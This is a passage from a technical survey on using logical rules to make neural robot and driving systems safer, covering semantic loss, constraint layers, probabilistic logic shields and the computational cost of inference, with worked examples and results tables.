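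NEUPRO is vulnerable to shortcuts, although the paper doesn't discuss them by name. "Holding" and "close" have the same role in the rule about sharp objects, so the network could swap them without changing any verdict. It could also mark "holding" as true in every scene and use "close" to mean "held and close". Shortcuts are less likely because the pretrained detector already separates people from scissors, the training data include violations, and different tasks share some predicates. Predicates trained on one task or set of objects also stayed accurate on others, which is good evidence against shortcuts because they tend to fail when the rules change.

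The direct evidence is weaker because each predicate was tested on only five images. Even if a detector classified all five correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. A stronger test would use many scenes in which only one condition holds, such as scissors in the gripper with nobody nearby, or scissors on a table beside a person.

### Rules that flag unfamiliar inputs

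Rules can also help show when a detector's output is less trustworthy. Kirchheim and Ortmeier use an MLN to spot images unlike those in the training data. For traffic signs, separate networks identify the type of sign, its colour and its shape, and 43 rules define which combinations are normal. If the networks identify a blue stop sign, the image breaks the rule that stop signs are red octagons.

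The system learns the rules' weights from familiar images. An image's score is minus the total weight of the rules it satisfies, and a higher score means a more unusual image. Breaking the stop-sign rule, which has a weight of about 4.89, raises the score by that amount. The score leaves out the normalising constant Z, which is the same for every image and so doesn't affect their order. The system then multiplies this score by the score from a conventional detector, which looks for unusual patterns inside a network.

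The traffic-sign dataset contains about 40,000 images of German signs. A second dataset, CelebA, has about 200,000 photographs of faces with labels such as "young" and "wearing lipstick". The unfamiliar images came from outside these datasets and included random noise and photographs of places, plants and animals. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50. "Ensemble" and "Mahalanobis" are conventional detectors. Ensemble relies on the confidence of several networks, and Mahalanobis measures how far an image lies from typical training images in a network's internal representation.

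| Method | Traffic signs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules alone | 86.2 | 51.1 |
| Weighted rules alone | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Ensemble alone | 99.80 | 83.4 |
| Ensemble with strict rules | 99.85 | 54.5 |
| Ensemble with weighted rules | 99.89 | 90.4 |
| Mahalanobis alone | 99.23 | 95.1 |
| Mahalanobis with weighted rules | 99.71 | 96.0 |

Weighting the rules made little difference for traffic signs, where the rules describe official designs and have almost no exceptions. It mattered much more for faces, because those rules have many exceptions and the labels contain errors. Strict rules rejected so many ordinary faces that adding them made the ensemble perform much worse. The gain over the best conventional detector was small on both datasets, though on traffic signs the false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity still fell from 0.86% to 0.54%.

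An automatic search through 702 candidate rules for faces kept five. One is that people who wear lipstick have no beard, and another is that people with heavy make-up have grey hair. The second is implausible as written, but a rule can have a negative weight, which means that breaking it makes an image look more normal. Anyone checking a learned rule therefore has to read its weight as well as its text. Kirchheim and Ortmeier also warn that rules about beards and gender could embed discrimination against people who are rare in the training data.

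The method depends on detectors that make different mistakes. When the three traffic-sign networks shared most of their parameters, the score of the weighted rules alone fell from 86.2 to 53.6, and adding the rules to the ensemble lowered its score slightly, from 99.14 to 98.88. Similarly, a rule requiring the delivery robot's camera and laser scanner outputs to match could reveal some of the 5% of people that the camera misses. A rule comparing two outputs of the same camera network would often fail to reveal them, because both outputs would indicate an empty corridor.

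## Enforcing the rules in training, outputs and actions

Even with good detectors, a rule has no effect until designers connect it to the system's behaviour. They can do this during training, in the network's output layer, or just before the system acts.

### A penalty during training

Semantic loss applies the rules during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat a network's output probabilities as independent and work out how likely a random draw from them is to satisfy the rule. The penalty, up to a constant factor, is

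loss = −log P(rule holds)

Suppose a network outputs 0.8 for PersonNear and 0.5 for Move. The robot breaks the rule PersonNear ⇒ not Move only if it moves while someone is near, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.6, and the loss is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. During training, developers multiply this loss by a weight they choose and add it to the network's ordinary loss.

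The network can reduce the penalty by lowering Move or by lowering PersonNear, which is a reasoning shortcut. Developers can prevent this shortcut by letting the penalty adjust only Move.

Semantic loss depends only on a rule's meaning, so equivalent formulas always give the same penalty. Fuzzy penalties can differ between equivalent formulas. When Xu and colleagues applied PSL-style operators to the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class, one formula gave a constant value and another gave a nearly constant one, so neither was useful for training the network.

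The method helps most when labels are scarce. With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, the one-class rule raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%, because it pushed the network towards a definite answer on the unlabelled images. When every image was labelled, the rule made no real difference because the network already satisfied it on the training data, so the penalty was close to zero. This is a serious limitation for safety, since a network can have almost no penalty in training and still break the rule on new inputs.

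Xu and colleagues also tested harder rules. One network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid, and another had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi. Semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7% to 70% and the share of valid rankings from 3% to 55%. The networks were simple and the rules were deliberately difficult, but 30% of the paths were still invalid.

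### Layers that exclude inconsistent outputs

A constraint layer makes rule-breaking outputs impossible. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace a network's last layer with one that computes

p(y|x) = q(y|x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to output y for input x. The factor c(x, y) is 1 if the output obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and Z(x) rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

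With PersonNear at 0.8 and Move at 0.5, the layer deletes the world where the robot moves near a person and divides the probabilities of the other three worlds by their sum, 0.6. This lowers Move from 0.5 to 0.17, but it also lowers PersonNear from 0.8 to 0.67, the same side effect as in Markov logic. Ahmed and colleagues let rules refer to yes-or-no inputs as well as outputs, so designers can supply PersonNear as an input, which the layer cannot change.

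The table gives the percentage of valid outputs in three of their tests, with the percentage of entirely correct outputs in brackets. The Warcraft task is to find the lowest-weight route across a video game map.

| Task | Ordinary network | With semantic loss | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path on a 4 × 4 grid | 7.0 (5.6) | 75.2 (28.5) | 100 (37.6) |
| Ranking of four kinds of sushi | 2.7 (1.0) | 69.8 (15.0) | 100 (20.8) |
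| Cheapest route on a Warcraft map | 56.9 (55.0) | 61.2 (59.4) | 100 (78.2) |

The layer improved both accuracy and compliance in every test. However, 79% of its sushi rankings followed the rules but were wrong. On the Warcraft maps, 22% of its routes differed from the correct one, although Ahmed and colleagues say these routes were almost as easy to travel as the best one. The layer guaranteed an unbroken route because the rules required it, but the choice of route still depended on what the network had learned about the terrain.

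*PiShield* (2024) presents a software package that corrects a network's predictions instead of recomputing their probabilities. Developers write the requirements as propositional formulas or linear inequalities, and the package builds a layer that makes any set of predictions comply with them. Developers can add the layer to a trained network or include it during training. *Casper* (2026) aims for the same guarantee on larger problems, with no special engineering beyond writing the rules.

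Any method that changes outputs to satisfy a rule can change an output that was already right. Suppose a network gives PersonNear 0.6 and Move 0.9, and a value above 0.5 counts as true. The smallest change that satisfies PersonNear ⇒ not Move is to lower PersonNear to 0.5, which lets the robot keep moving even if a person is near. Designers should therefore specify which outputs a layer may change. Even then, the layer guarantees only that the outputs are consistent with one another, not that they are accurate.

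### Shields that reject actions

A shield works on the agent's actions, so it can protect people from a network trained without rules. Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent's *policy* gives each available action a probability in each situation. Agents try many bad actions while they learn, so a shield is useful during training and after it.

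*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers usually build a shield. They start with a model of how the environment responds to actions and keep only the features that matter for safety. They then state a safety property and the probability with which the shield must maintain it. Software works out in advance which actions are acceptable in each situation. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. For a worst-case guarantee, developers can treat chance events as an opponent's moves.

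Because it plans ahead, such a shield can keep the delivery robot out of a corridor where it would later be unable to stop safely. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, though, and nobody has reliable probabilities for how patients move around a ward. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) studies shields that estimate such probabilities while the agent learns. These shields may be overcautious at first and become more accurate with experience. Developers must still know in advance which outcomes are possible.

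### Probabilistic logic shields

Many shields classify each action as either safe or unsafe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead use a ProbLog program to estimate how likely each action is to be safe, and then adjust the policy in proportion:

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) × π(a|s) / P(safe|s)

In this formula, π(a|s) is the original probability of action a in situation s, and π⁺(a|s) is the new probability. P(safe|s) is the average safety of the original policy, which is the sum of P(safe|s, a) × π(a|s) over all actions.

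In their example, a car approaches a red light with another vehicle to its right. The detectors give a probability of 0.8 for an obstacle in front, 0.2 for one on the left and 0.5 for one on the right. AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023) lists all three crash clauses: accelerating with an obstacle in front causes a crash with probability 0.9, and turning left or right with an obstacle on that side causes one with probability 0.4. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

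| Action | Original policy | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.17 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.140 | 0.24 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.17 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.16 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.27 |

The products add up to 0.592, the safety of the original policy. Dividing each product by 0.592 gives the last column. The safety of the shielded policy is 0.763, so the estimated chance of a crash falls from 41% to 24%.

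That is a real improvement, but the car still accelerates towards a red light almost one time in four. If it made ten such decisions in a row and nothing else changed, it would accelerate at least once with probability 0.93. The shield also makes turning right more likely, despite a 20% chance of a crash, because turning right is safer than the policy is on average. "Do nothing" counts as completely safe only because no clause marks it as unsafe. If the car is already rolling towards the light, doing nothing might be one of the worst options.

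### What the guarantee covers

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original. If s is the safety of an action drawn from the original policy, then the original policy's safety is the average of s, and the shielded policy's safety is the average of s² divided by the average of s. The average of s² is always at least the square of the average of s, so dividing it by the average of s gives at least the original policy's safety.

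The same algebra shows that the improvement equals the variance of s divided by its average. The shield therefore helps most when some actions are much safer than others. If every action has a 90% chance of causing a crash, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing. The theorem compares two policies and sets no upper limit on risk. It also relies on the shield's estimates, so a detector error can make the shielded policy actually more dangerous than the unshielded one.

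The shield can have little effect when the policy gives a risky action a high probability. In the earlier ProbLog program for the delivery robot, moving was safe with probability 0.28 and staying with probability 1, so the shield multiplies the odds of moving by 0.28. If the policy moves with probability 0.9, the shielded robot still moves with probability 0.72, and if the policy moves with probability 0.99, the shielded robot moves with probability 0.97. The shield has the same effect as a soft rule against moving with a weight of −ln 0.28 ≈ 1.27. It excludes an action only when the action has no chance of being safe.

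In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Debot, Venturato and colleagues (2025) built shields for the dungeon game MiniHack. They gave their agents perfect information about nearby lava, so a step into lava could have a safety of exactly 0. Users can add lava or change the shield without retraining the agent. On one level, the floor is slippery and an agent can slide into lava by accident, so the shield can only reduce the danger.

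Shields that reject actions can do much better than probabilistic ones in clear cases. Suppose a shield for the car treats any obstacle with a probability of at least 0.5 as certain, and rejects actions that would move the car towards one. It rules out accelerating and turning right, which leaves the other three actions equally likely. The estimated chance of a crash is then under 3%, compared with 24% for the probabilistic shield. But if the probability of an obstacle in front drops to 0.4, this shield treats the road ahead as clear. It still rejects the right turn, which raises the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.63. The probabilistic shield uses the 0.4 directly and lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.41.

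### Learning with a shield

A rejecting shield can also interfere with learning. The usual training method updates the original policy as though that policy had chosen every action, even though the shield filtered the choices. As a result, the agent may never find the best policy, even with perfect safety information. Yang and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training the shielded policy directly.

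The shield still lets some dangerous actions through, and if one of them earns a high reward, training will make it more likely. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, −log P(safe|s), computed for the shielded policy. This is semantic loss applied to the statement "the agent is safe". For the car, the loss is −ln 0.763 ≈ 0.27.

They claim that training with both parts converges to an optimal policy if the shield has perfect safety information in every situation. Under that condition, the method reduces to ordinary policy-gradient learning on the shielded policy, so they rely on a standard theorem about such learning. For neural networks, these theorems generally guarantee only a policy that small changes cannot improve. Perfect safety information is also far from realistic for a robot with a camera, so the experiments are more informative than the convergence claim.

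Yang and colleagues tested three simple games, each in an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, the agent must keep a car off the grass. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and its detectors were more than 99% accurate. The table shows the number of violations during training, scaled from 0 to 1 for each task. The last row gives the average across the six tasks.

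| Task | No shield | Rejecting shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, unreliable moves | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

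The probabilistic shield more than halved violations on average, and the shielded agents earned slightly higher rewards than those without a shield. The comparison slightly favors the shield, because Yang and colleagues chose, for each task, the safety-loss weight that gave the fewest violations. Violations were still common. In Pacman with one ghost, a score of 0.65 means more than 4,500 violations.

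Perfect detectors hardly helped, with an average of 0.34 for the probabilistic shield, so most of the remaining violations must have come from something other than perception. In Car Racing, the rules ignored the car's momentum, so an action that looked safe could still carry the car onto the grass. On the smoother track, the agent committed more violations with the rejecting shield than without a shield, even with perfect detectors.

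Removing either part of the training method increased average violations, from 0.33 to 0.49 without the safety loss and to 0.55 without learning from rewards through the shielded policy. On the curlier track, raising the safety weight from 0.5 to 5 also increased violations, from 0.17 to 0.77, and cut the reward by more than two thirds.

### Looking further ahead

These shields check the next action or the next few. Yang and colleagues extended the horizon in Pacman by adding detectors and rules for later steps. Violations fell from 0.82 with one step to 0.57 with three, but each evaluation took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.01. Four steps took 27 seconds, and they reported no results for an agent with that horizon.

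*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the horizon with less computation. Its agent chooses between *options*, behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". An option's safety is the expected product of the safety of its steps. If each of 20 steps is 99% safe, the whole option is about 82% safe.

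Calculating this product in advance would require a model of the environment, so a neural network learns to estimate it. After each step, the estimate for the current position moves towards the safety of that step multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest of the option, or by 1 if the option has finished. The shield then applies Yang and colleagues' formula to options instead of single actions.

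Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two maps of a simulated city. On one, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, which imitates momentum. Compared with a one-step shield, option shielding reduced violations by 98% when the safety estimates came from an earlier training phase, and by 75% when the agent learned them along the way. On the other map, agents with a one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal, whereas agents with option shielding learned to reach it.

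These are large gains, but the tests used a grid world, correct rules, error-free sensors and options that people had defined. Multiplying the safety probabilities of separate steps can also understate the safety of a whole trip. If a robot spends 20 steps passing a shape that has a 5% chance of being a person in danger, the product is 0.36, although the real chance of a safe trip may be close to 0.95. Once the agent has chosen an option, it carries on to the next junction, so a hospital robot would still need a separate rule to stop it when someone steps out halfway.

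### Several agents

A hospital with 24 robots must also consider how they affect one another. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent its own shield. They prove that each shielded policy is at least as safe in expectation as the original, according to that agent's shield. This doesn't guarantee that every step is safe. It also doesn't cover dangers that arise only from a combination of actions, such as two robots entering the same doorway, unless each shield takes the other robot into account. They also extend shields to another family of learning methods, but prove convergence only for tables and linear models, again with perfect safety information.

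Their experiments use games about cooperation, and "safe" means whatever the shield encourages. In Stag-Hunt, two players earn most if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone is penalized. Without shields, agents settled for hares and earned about 2 points each per round. A shield that forbade hunting hares raised this to 5. In a grid version, a strict shield increased the average reward per episode from 16 to 393, but the number of penalties for hunting alone doubled, from 5.5 to 11. The agents complied well with the shield's definition of safety, but that definition did not include the risk of hunting alone.

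### Choosing where to apply a rule

| Method | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on | Constraints it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | Nothing on new inputs | – | Background knowledge, where an occasional breach does little harm |
| Constraint layer | No output breaks the rules | A complete set of rules about the outputs | Structural rules, such as "a route has no gaps" |
| Shield that rejects actions | The risk stays within a chosen limit, often over many steps | A correct model of the environment and accurate detectors | Severe harms in a well-understood setting |
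| Probabilistic logic shield | The policy is at least as safe as before | Correct estimates of each action's risk | Matters of degree, and learning in simulation |

For the delivery robot, semantic loss can help the camera network learn that nothing is both a person and a coat stand, if training also includes labelled images of people. A constraint layer can ensure that a planned route is unbroken and avoids closed wards. The rule about people concerns what the robot does, so it needs a shield on the motion controller. The driving systems SafeAuto and GuardAD also check proposed actions, and guardrails check text in much the same way.

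A probabilistic shield alone is too weak for that job. A sensible design would first reject every action whose estimated safety falls below a fixed limit, then use the probabilistic formula to choose among the rest. In the car example, a limit of 0.9 removes the same two actions as the rejecting shield. If no action meets the limit, the system takes its default action. Developers should train the agent with the limit in place, since a policy trained without it may get stuck when the actions it usually picks are blocked.

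## Making inference fast enough

A shield has to estimate how safe each action is before the robot takes it. This takes a computer almost no time with the delivery robot's two rules, but it can become impossible with more rules and objects. Designers then have to decide what to give up.

### Where the cost comes from

A rule with k variables has n^k ground instances when there are n objects. "No robot may stand next to two others" has three variables, so a fleet of 24 robots gives 24³ = 13,824 ground instances and a fleet of 500 gives 125 million. If every robot's position is known, the rule layer only has to check each instance once, which is quick for the smaller fleet and manageable for the larger one.

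Inference takes much longer when some statements are undecided, because m undecided statements allow 2^m possible worlds. That is about a million worlds for 20 statements and a trillion for 40. A computer that scores a billion worlds per second would need a millisecond for 20 statements, 18 minutes for 40 and more than 36 years for 60.

Exact probabilistic inference reduces to *weighted model counting*, adding up the weights of all possible worlds that satisfy a formula. ProbLog queries, semantic loss and the constant Z in Markov logic all require such sums. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

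Many problems are easier than the worst case because they split into parts. Suppose there are three undecided statements about each of the hospital's 24 robots. Together, these statements allow 2⁷² possible worlds, but if no rule links one robot to another, the rule layer can solve 24 separate problems with eight worlds each. A single rule about shared doorways would join the problems together.

### Finding only the best world

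A system can save time by looking only for the most probable world. For weighted true-or-false rules, this is the weighted MaxSAT problem, which means finding the truth values that satisfy the greatest total weight of ground instances. The problem is still hard in the worst case, but a solver can abandon a partial assignment once its penalties exceed those of the best complete assignment so far. In their 2026 paper on misconceptions about the field, Marra and colleagues note that solvers for the related satisfiability problem can handle millions of variables. Early Markov logic systems relied on local search, which is fast but can miss the most probable world. It starts from random truth values and repeatedly flips the value of a statement in some broken ground instance.

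The best world can also be misleading. Suppose each of ten places independently has a 0.1 chance of containing a person. In the most probable world all ten are empty, but the probability of that world is only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A rule layer that considers only the best world would let the vehicle continue despite a 65% chance that somebody is there.

PSL avoids the exponential search because its penalty is convex, so a solver that keeps reducing it cannot get stuck at a poor answer. The original PSL solver solves a small problem for each ground instance and averages the answers, repeating both steps until the answers agree. Every pass still visits every ground instance, and the result is again a single best answer, usually without a probability.

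### Using symmetry

*Lifted inference* handles interchangeable objects as a group. In the earlier example of ten people whom no camera had detected, the safety rule alone lowered P(Move) to 0.003. Listing the possible worlds would mean scoring 2¹¹ = 2,048 of them. But every person contributes the same factor, which is 1 + e² if the robot moves and 2e² if it stays, so

P(Move) = (1 + e²)¹⁰ / ((1 + e²)¹⁰ + (2e²)¹⁰) ≈ 0.003

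A building with a thousand people would take hardly any more work.

Once a camera gives each person a different probability, people are no longer interchangeable. This rule would still split into one factor per person, but rules that relate people to each other generally would not. *LogicMP* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of transitivity: if a is linked to b and b to c, then a is linked to c. Exact counting is intractable in general even for this one rule.

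### Compiling the rules in advance

Rules change less often than camera images, so designers can do the hardest part of the work before the robot leaves the workshop. The rule PersonNear ⇒ not Move holds if nobody is near or if the robot stays. Adding the probabilities of those two cases would count some worlds twice, because both can be true. A compiler therefore rewrites the rule as two cases that exclude each other: nobody is near, or somebody is near and the robot stays. It then turns "or" into addition and "and" into multiplication. If p is the probability of PersonNear and m is the probability of Move,

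P(rule holds) = (1 − p) + p × (1 − m)

With p = 0.8 and m = 0.5 this gives 0.6, as in the semantic loss example. This expression is a *probabilistic circuit*, a graph of sums and products. A new camera image changes only the input numbers, and evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size.

The circuit may be enormous, because compilation is #P-hard and its size can grow exponentially with the formula. Designers also have to recompile when they change a rule or the number of objects changes.

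The irregular structure of circuits suits graphics processors (GPUs) poorly, so many systems evaluated them one node at a time on an ordinary processor. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) arranges the nodes in layers, so that each layer depends only on the one before it, and merges identical parts. A GPU can then compute a whole layer at once. This made evaluation faster by several orders of magnitude but does not make compilation easier.

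A GPU doesn't always make inference faster. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) presents a GPU logic engine from the company Brainyblaze and compares it with ProbLog2, an older system that runs on ordinary processors. Both gave correct answers to five small exact queries, but ProbLog2 was 45 to 100 times faster. XLOG spends a fixed amount of time starting the GPU, compiling the circuit and verifying that the circuit matches the formula. In a separate test, verification accounted for about 99% of the compilation time. A safety system should probably still verify its circuits, since a compiler bug could corrupt every later answer, but it only has to verify each one once. When XLOG trained a network to add handwritten digits, the first pass through the data took 71.7 seconds and later passes, which reused the circuit, took 0.25 seconds.

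Circuits multiply many small probabilities, and a cheap chip with limited precision may round the product to zero. If that product is the probability of harm, the shield would let the action through. *Hardware-efficient tractable probabilistic inference for TinyML Neurosymbolic AI applications* (Leslin, Trapp and Andraud, 2025) replaces each parameter with its nth root and raises the final result to the nth power. On a small microcontroller, this allowed 32-bit arithmetic instead of 64-bit and made inference 4.67 times faster on average. The method is exact for products but not for sums with several non-zero terms, so it is safe for scoring a single complete world but not for adding up risks across many worlds. With square roots, for example, the robot's circuit above would return 1.17 instead of 0.6.

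*REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the robot dataset of the same name, presents a chip designed for logical and probabilistic reasoning. The researchers first timed six neurosymbolic systems on a desktop computer with a GPU and found that reasoning took 35% to 65% of the running time. It took 63% in the guardrail R2-Guard, which clusters its rules to limit reasoning time. In simulation, the chip was about 12 times as fast as a desktop GPU and 50 times as fast as a small GPU of the kind used in robots.

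The design also saves memory by pruning connections that carry little probability across a dataset. Pruning hardly changed R2-Guard's scores, which fell from 0.758 to 0.752 on one test and rose from 0.878 to 0.881 on another. But it could also remove a connection that matters only for a rare hazard, since such a connection carries little probability across ordinary data. Wan and colleagues' bound on the damage from pruning limits only the average loss over the dataset, so the error in a rare case could still be large.

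### Approximating the probabilities

*Mean-field inference* gives each statement its own probability and adjusts these probabilities in turn until they settle. Take an urgent delivery with the camera at 0.8 and the usual weights of 2 and 1. The updates are

log odds of Move = 1 − 2 × P(PersonNear)

log odds of PersonNear = 1.39 − 2 × P(Move)

The estimates settle at 0.44 for Move and 0.62 for PersonNear, close to the exact values of 0.46 and 0.60. But the method treats the two statements as independent, so it estimates the probability that matters most for safety, that the robot moves while somebody is near, as 0.62 × 0.44 ≈ 0.27. The exact value is 0.16. Here the method overestimates the danger. For two hazards that tend to occur together, it would underestimate the chance of both.

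LogicMP makes mean-field inference fast for Markov logic. For the transitivity rule, the update for the link between a and c sums, over every b, the product of the probabilities for the a–b and b–c links. This is a matrix multiplication, which GPUs do efficiently. Xu and colleagues used the rule to decide which of up to 512 pieces of text on a scanned form belong together. With 512 pieces, there are 512² ≈ 262,000 undecided statements and 512³ ≈ 134 million ground instances of the rule. Inference took 0.03 seconds, while circuit methods failed during compilation. On older Markov logic datasets, LogicMP was about ten times as fast as competing methods. However, mean-field inference generally offers no bound on the error in its probabilities.

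*Sampling* draws possible worlds at random and counts how many are safe. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of worlds, but rare harms are easy to miss. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone, a thousand samples will miss that harm about 90% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, the rule layer needs about 3,000 independent samples without any harm. Independent samples are hard to get in Markov logic. Samplers usually move from one world to the next by changing one statement at a time, and strong rules can trap them among similar worlds.

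For safety, the most useful approximations give *certified bounds*. Suppose a solver runs out of time after finding safe possible worlds with a total probability of 0.90 and harmful ones with a total of 0.02. The remaining 0.08 is unexamined, so the risk lies between 0.02 and 0.10. Marra and colleagues describe algorithms that keep narrowing such a range until they reach the desired precision or run out of computation. The rule layer can compare the upper end of the range with its risk limit. If the range is still wide, the robot may stop unnecessarily, but the approximation won't make the shield treat a dangerous action as safe.

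### How large the errors can become

*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) measures approximation errors on Sudoku, because mathematicians already know how many valid boards exist. The 4 × 4 version has 288. A common shortcut finds the probability that each rule holds for random digits and multiplies these figures as if the rules were independent. There are 56 rules of the form "these two cells differ", and each holds three quarters of the time, so the estimate is

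4¹⁶ × (3/4)⁵⁶ ≈ 433

This estimate is only 1.5 times too high. But widely used compilers need true-or-false statements such as "this cell contains a 3". Written that way, the same puzzle has 64 statements and 336 rules, and the estimate falls to about 7 × 10⁻²², which is too low by about 24 orders of magnitude, although the valid boards are the same. Repeating a rule can also change the result. If a robot's rule holds with probability 0.9 and two departments enter it, the shortcut gives 0.81 instead of 0.9.

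The best exact compilers can handle 6 × 6 Sudoku, but none can compile the ordinary 9 × 9 puzzle in reasonable time. The paper's own method, APRICOT, stores rules as compressed tables and compresses them again after combining them. One version estimated the number of 6 × 6 boards in 42 seconds and was wrong by a factor of 20. Another, which combined the rules in a random order, took 95 seconds and was wrong by a factor of about 2,600. Both versions used the independence shortcut for the last five groups of rules. On arithmetic and image tasks, a version without the shortcut was usually far more accurate than the shortcut alone.

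Some of the 9 × 9 approximations had nearly the right total but separated valid boards from invalid ones poorly. A shield with this fault could estimate the overall rate of harm correctly and still approve the wrong actions.

APRICOT can provide an error bound if it uses a suitable compression method and skips the independence shortcut, which has no useful bound. The bound adds up the errors from every rule, so with 810 rules in a 9 × 9 puzzle and an error of 0.001 in each, the total could be about 0.8, which is useless for a probability between 0 and 1.

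Crude approximations do less damage in training. Networks trained with the shortcut still identified nearly 99% of the symbols in Sudoku puzzles, but they did much worse on longer sums, where neighbouring columns have to agree on the digit carried between them. A designer might reasonably train with a crude approximation and use a stricter method in the finished robot.

### Whether poor scaling is a misconception

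Marra and colleagues list "Probabilistic circuits and NeSy cannot scale" among the field's misconceptions ("NeSy" is short for neurosymbolic). They argue that the time inference takes depends on the representation, the question, the structure of the problem and the accuracy required. Faster hardware, sampling, bounds and learned approximations each reduce a different part of that time. One of their examples is protein design, where researchers have trained systems on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. They conclude that the approach may still scale even when exact inference is intractable.

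The results so far support that conclusion, but they also show trade-offs in the larger systems. The times below were measured on different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | Task | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbLog2 | One small exact query | 0.009–0.019 s | Exact |
| XLOG | The same queries | 0.79–0.87 s | Exact, with a verified circuit |
| XLOG with a compiled circuit | One digit-addition query in training | 0.001 s | Exact |
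| REASON (simulated chip) | A reasoning task | 0.8 s | Similar accuracy after pruning |
| LogicMP | 262,000 linked statements | 0.03 s | Approximate |
| APRICOT | Counting 6 × 6 Sudoku boards | 42 s | Wrong by a factor of 20 |
| Exact compilers | Counting 9 × 9 Sudoku boards | Not feasible | None |

Exact inference has worked on problems that are small or have a convenient structure, while larger problems have been solved approximately. In protein design, for example, the training method avoids the sum over all worlds by predicting each part from the others, and a solver then looks for a single best design. This is sensible for proteins, which a laboratory can test afterwards, but it doesn't give a robot the probability that its next movement will hurt someone. Marra and colleagues say that exact probabilistic certification is "particularly demanding" and that longer horizons can greatly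 increase the computation shields need. Some neurosymbolic systems do scale, but exact guarantees for large, tightly connected problems remain out of reach.

Standard benchmarks can hide this difference. In the popular task of adding handwritten numbers, each column affects the next only through the carried digit, so exact compilation with a suitable ordering scales well as the numbers get longer. Multiplication links the digits much more closely, and the exact compiler in the Sudoku study failed on the harder multiplication cases even though no number had more than three digits. Dubrovin and colleagues describe digit addition as a small task that mainly demonstrates correctness. It also isn't a safety task, since it has no deadline, rare hazards or actions that could hurt anyone.

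### What a safety system can afford

A small, fixed rule set takes little computation. Ten true-or-false predicates give 1,024 possible worlds, and even a slow program can add up their probabilities in well under a second. The designers can also compile and verify the circuit in advance. Doing so on every query would be a mistake because of the delay. If a robot and a person approach each other at one metre per second each, a delay of 0.8 seconds uses up 1.6 of the six metres in which Toyota's robot begins to turn. ProbLog2's slowest query would use up about four centimetres.

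Inference is harder over long time horizons. Ten predicates evaluated ten times per second over five seconds give 500 statements. If each step depends only on the previous one, the rule layer can carry forward a probability for each of the 1,024 states. This takes about 52 million multiplications over the 50 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in time. But if 24 robots interact and each has ten predicates, there are 2²⁴⁰ joint states at every step, so this method is impossible. The designers could instead fix each predicate as true or false and check the rules directly. That is fast for any realistic fleet, but it discards the uncertainty that the probabilities represent.

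An approximation without an error bound weakens any guarantee that depends on it, including Yang and colleagues' theorem about shields. Suppose the designers allow a 1% risk and the rule layer estimates 0.1%. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 20, as in the Sudoku test, the true risk could be as high as 2%. The rule layer should therefore act on a certified upper bound on the risk, and the motion controller should stop the robot if no bound below the limit arrives before the deadline.

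## Results in robots, drones and driving

Exact inference takes almost no time when a system has few actions to choose from. *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov logic network to check the actions that a driving model proposes. In one of its datasets the car has four speeds and three directions, so the network compares only 12 possible worlds. In this system, what the rules cover and how much they change the car's behaviour matter more than inference speed.

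### SafeAuto: traffic rules for a driving model

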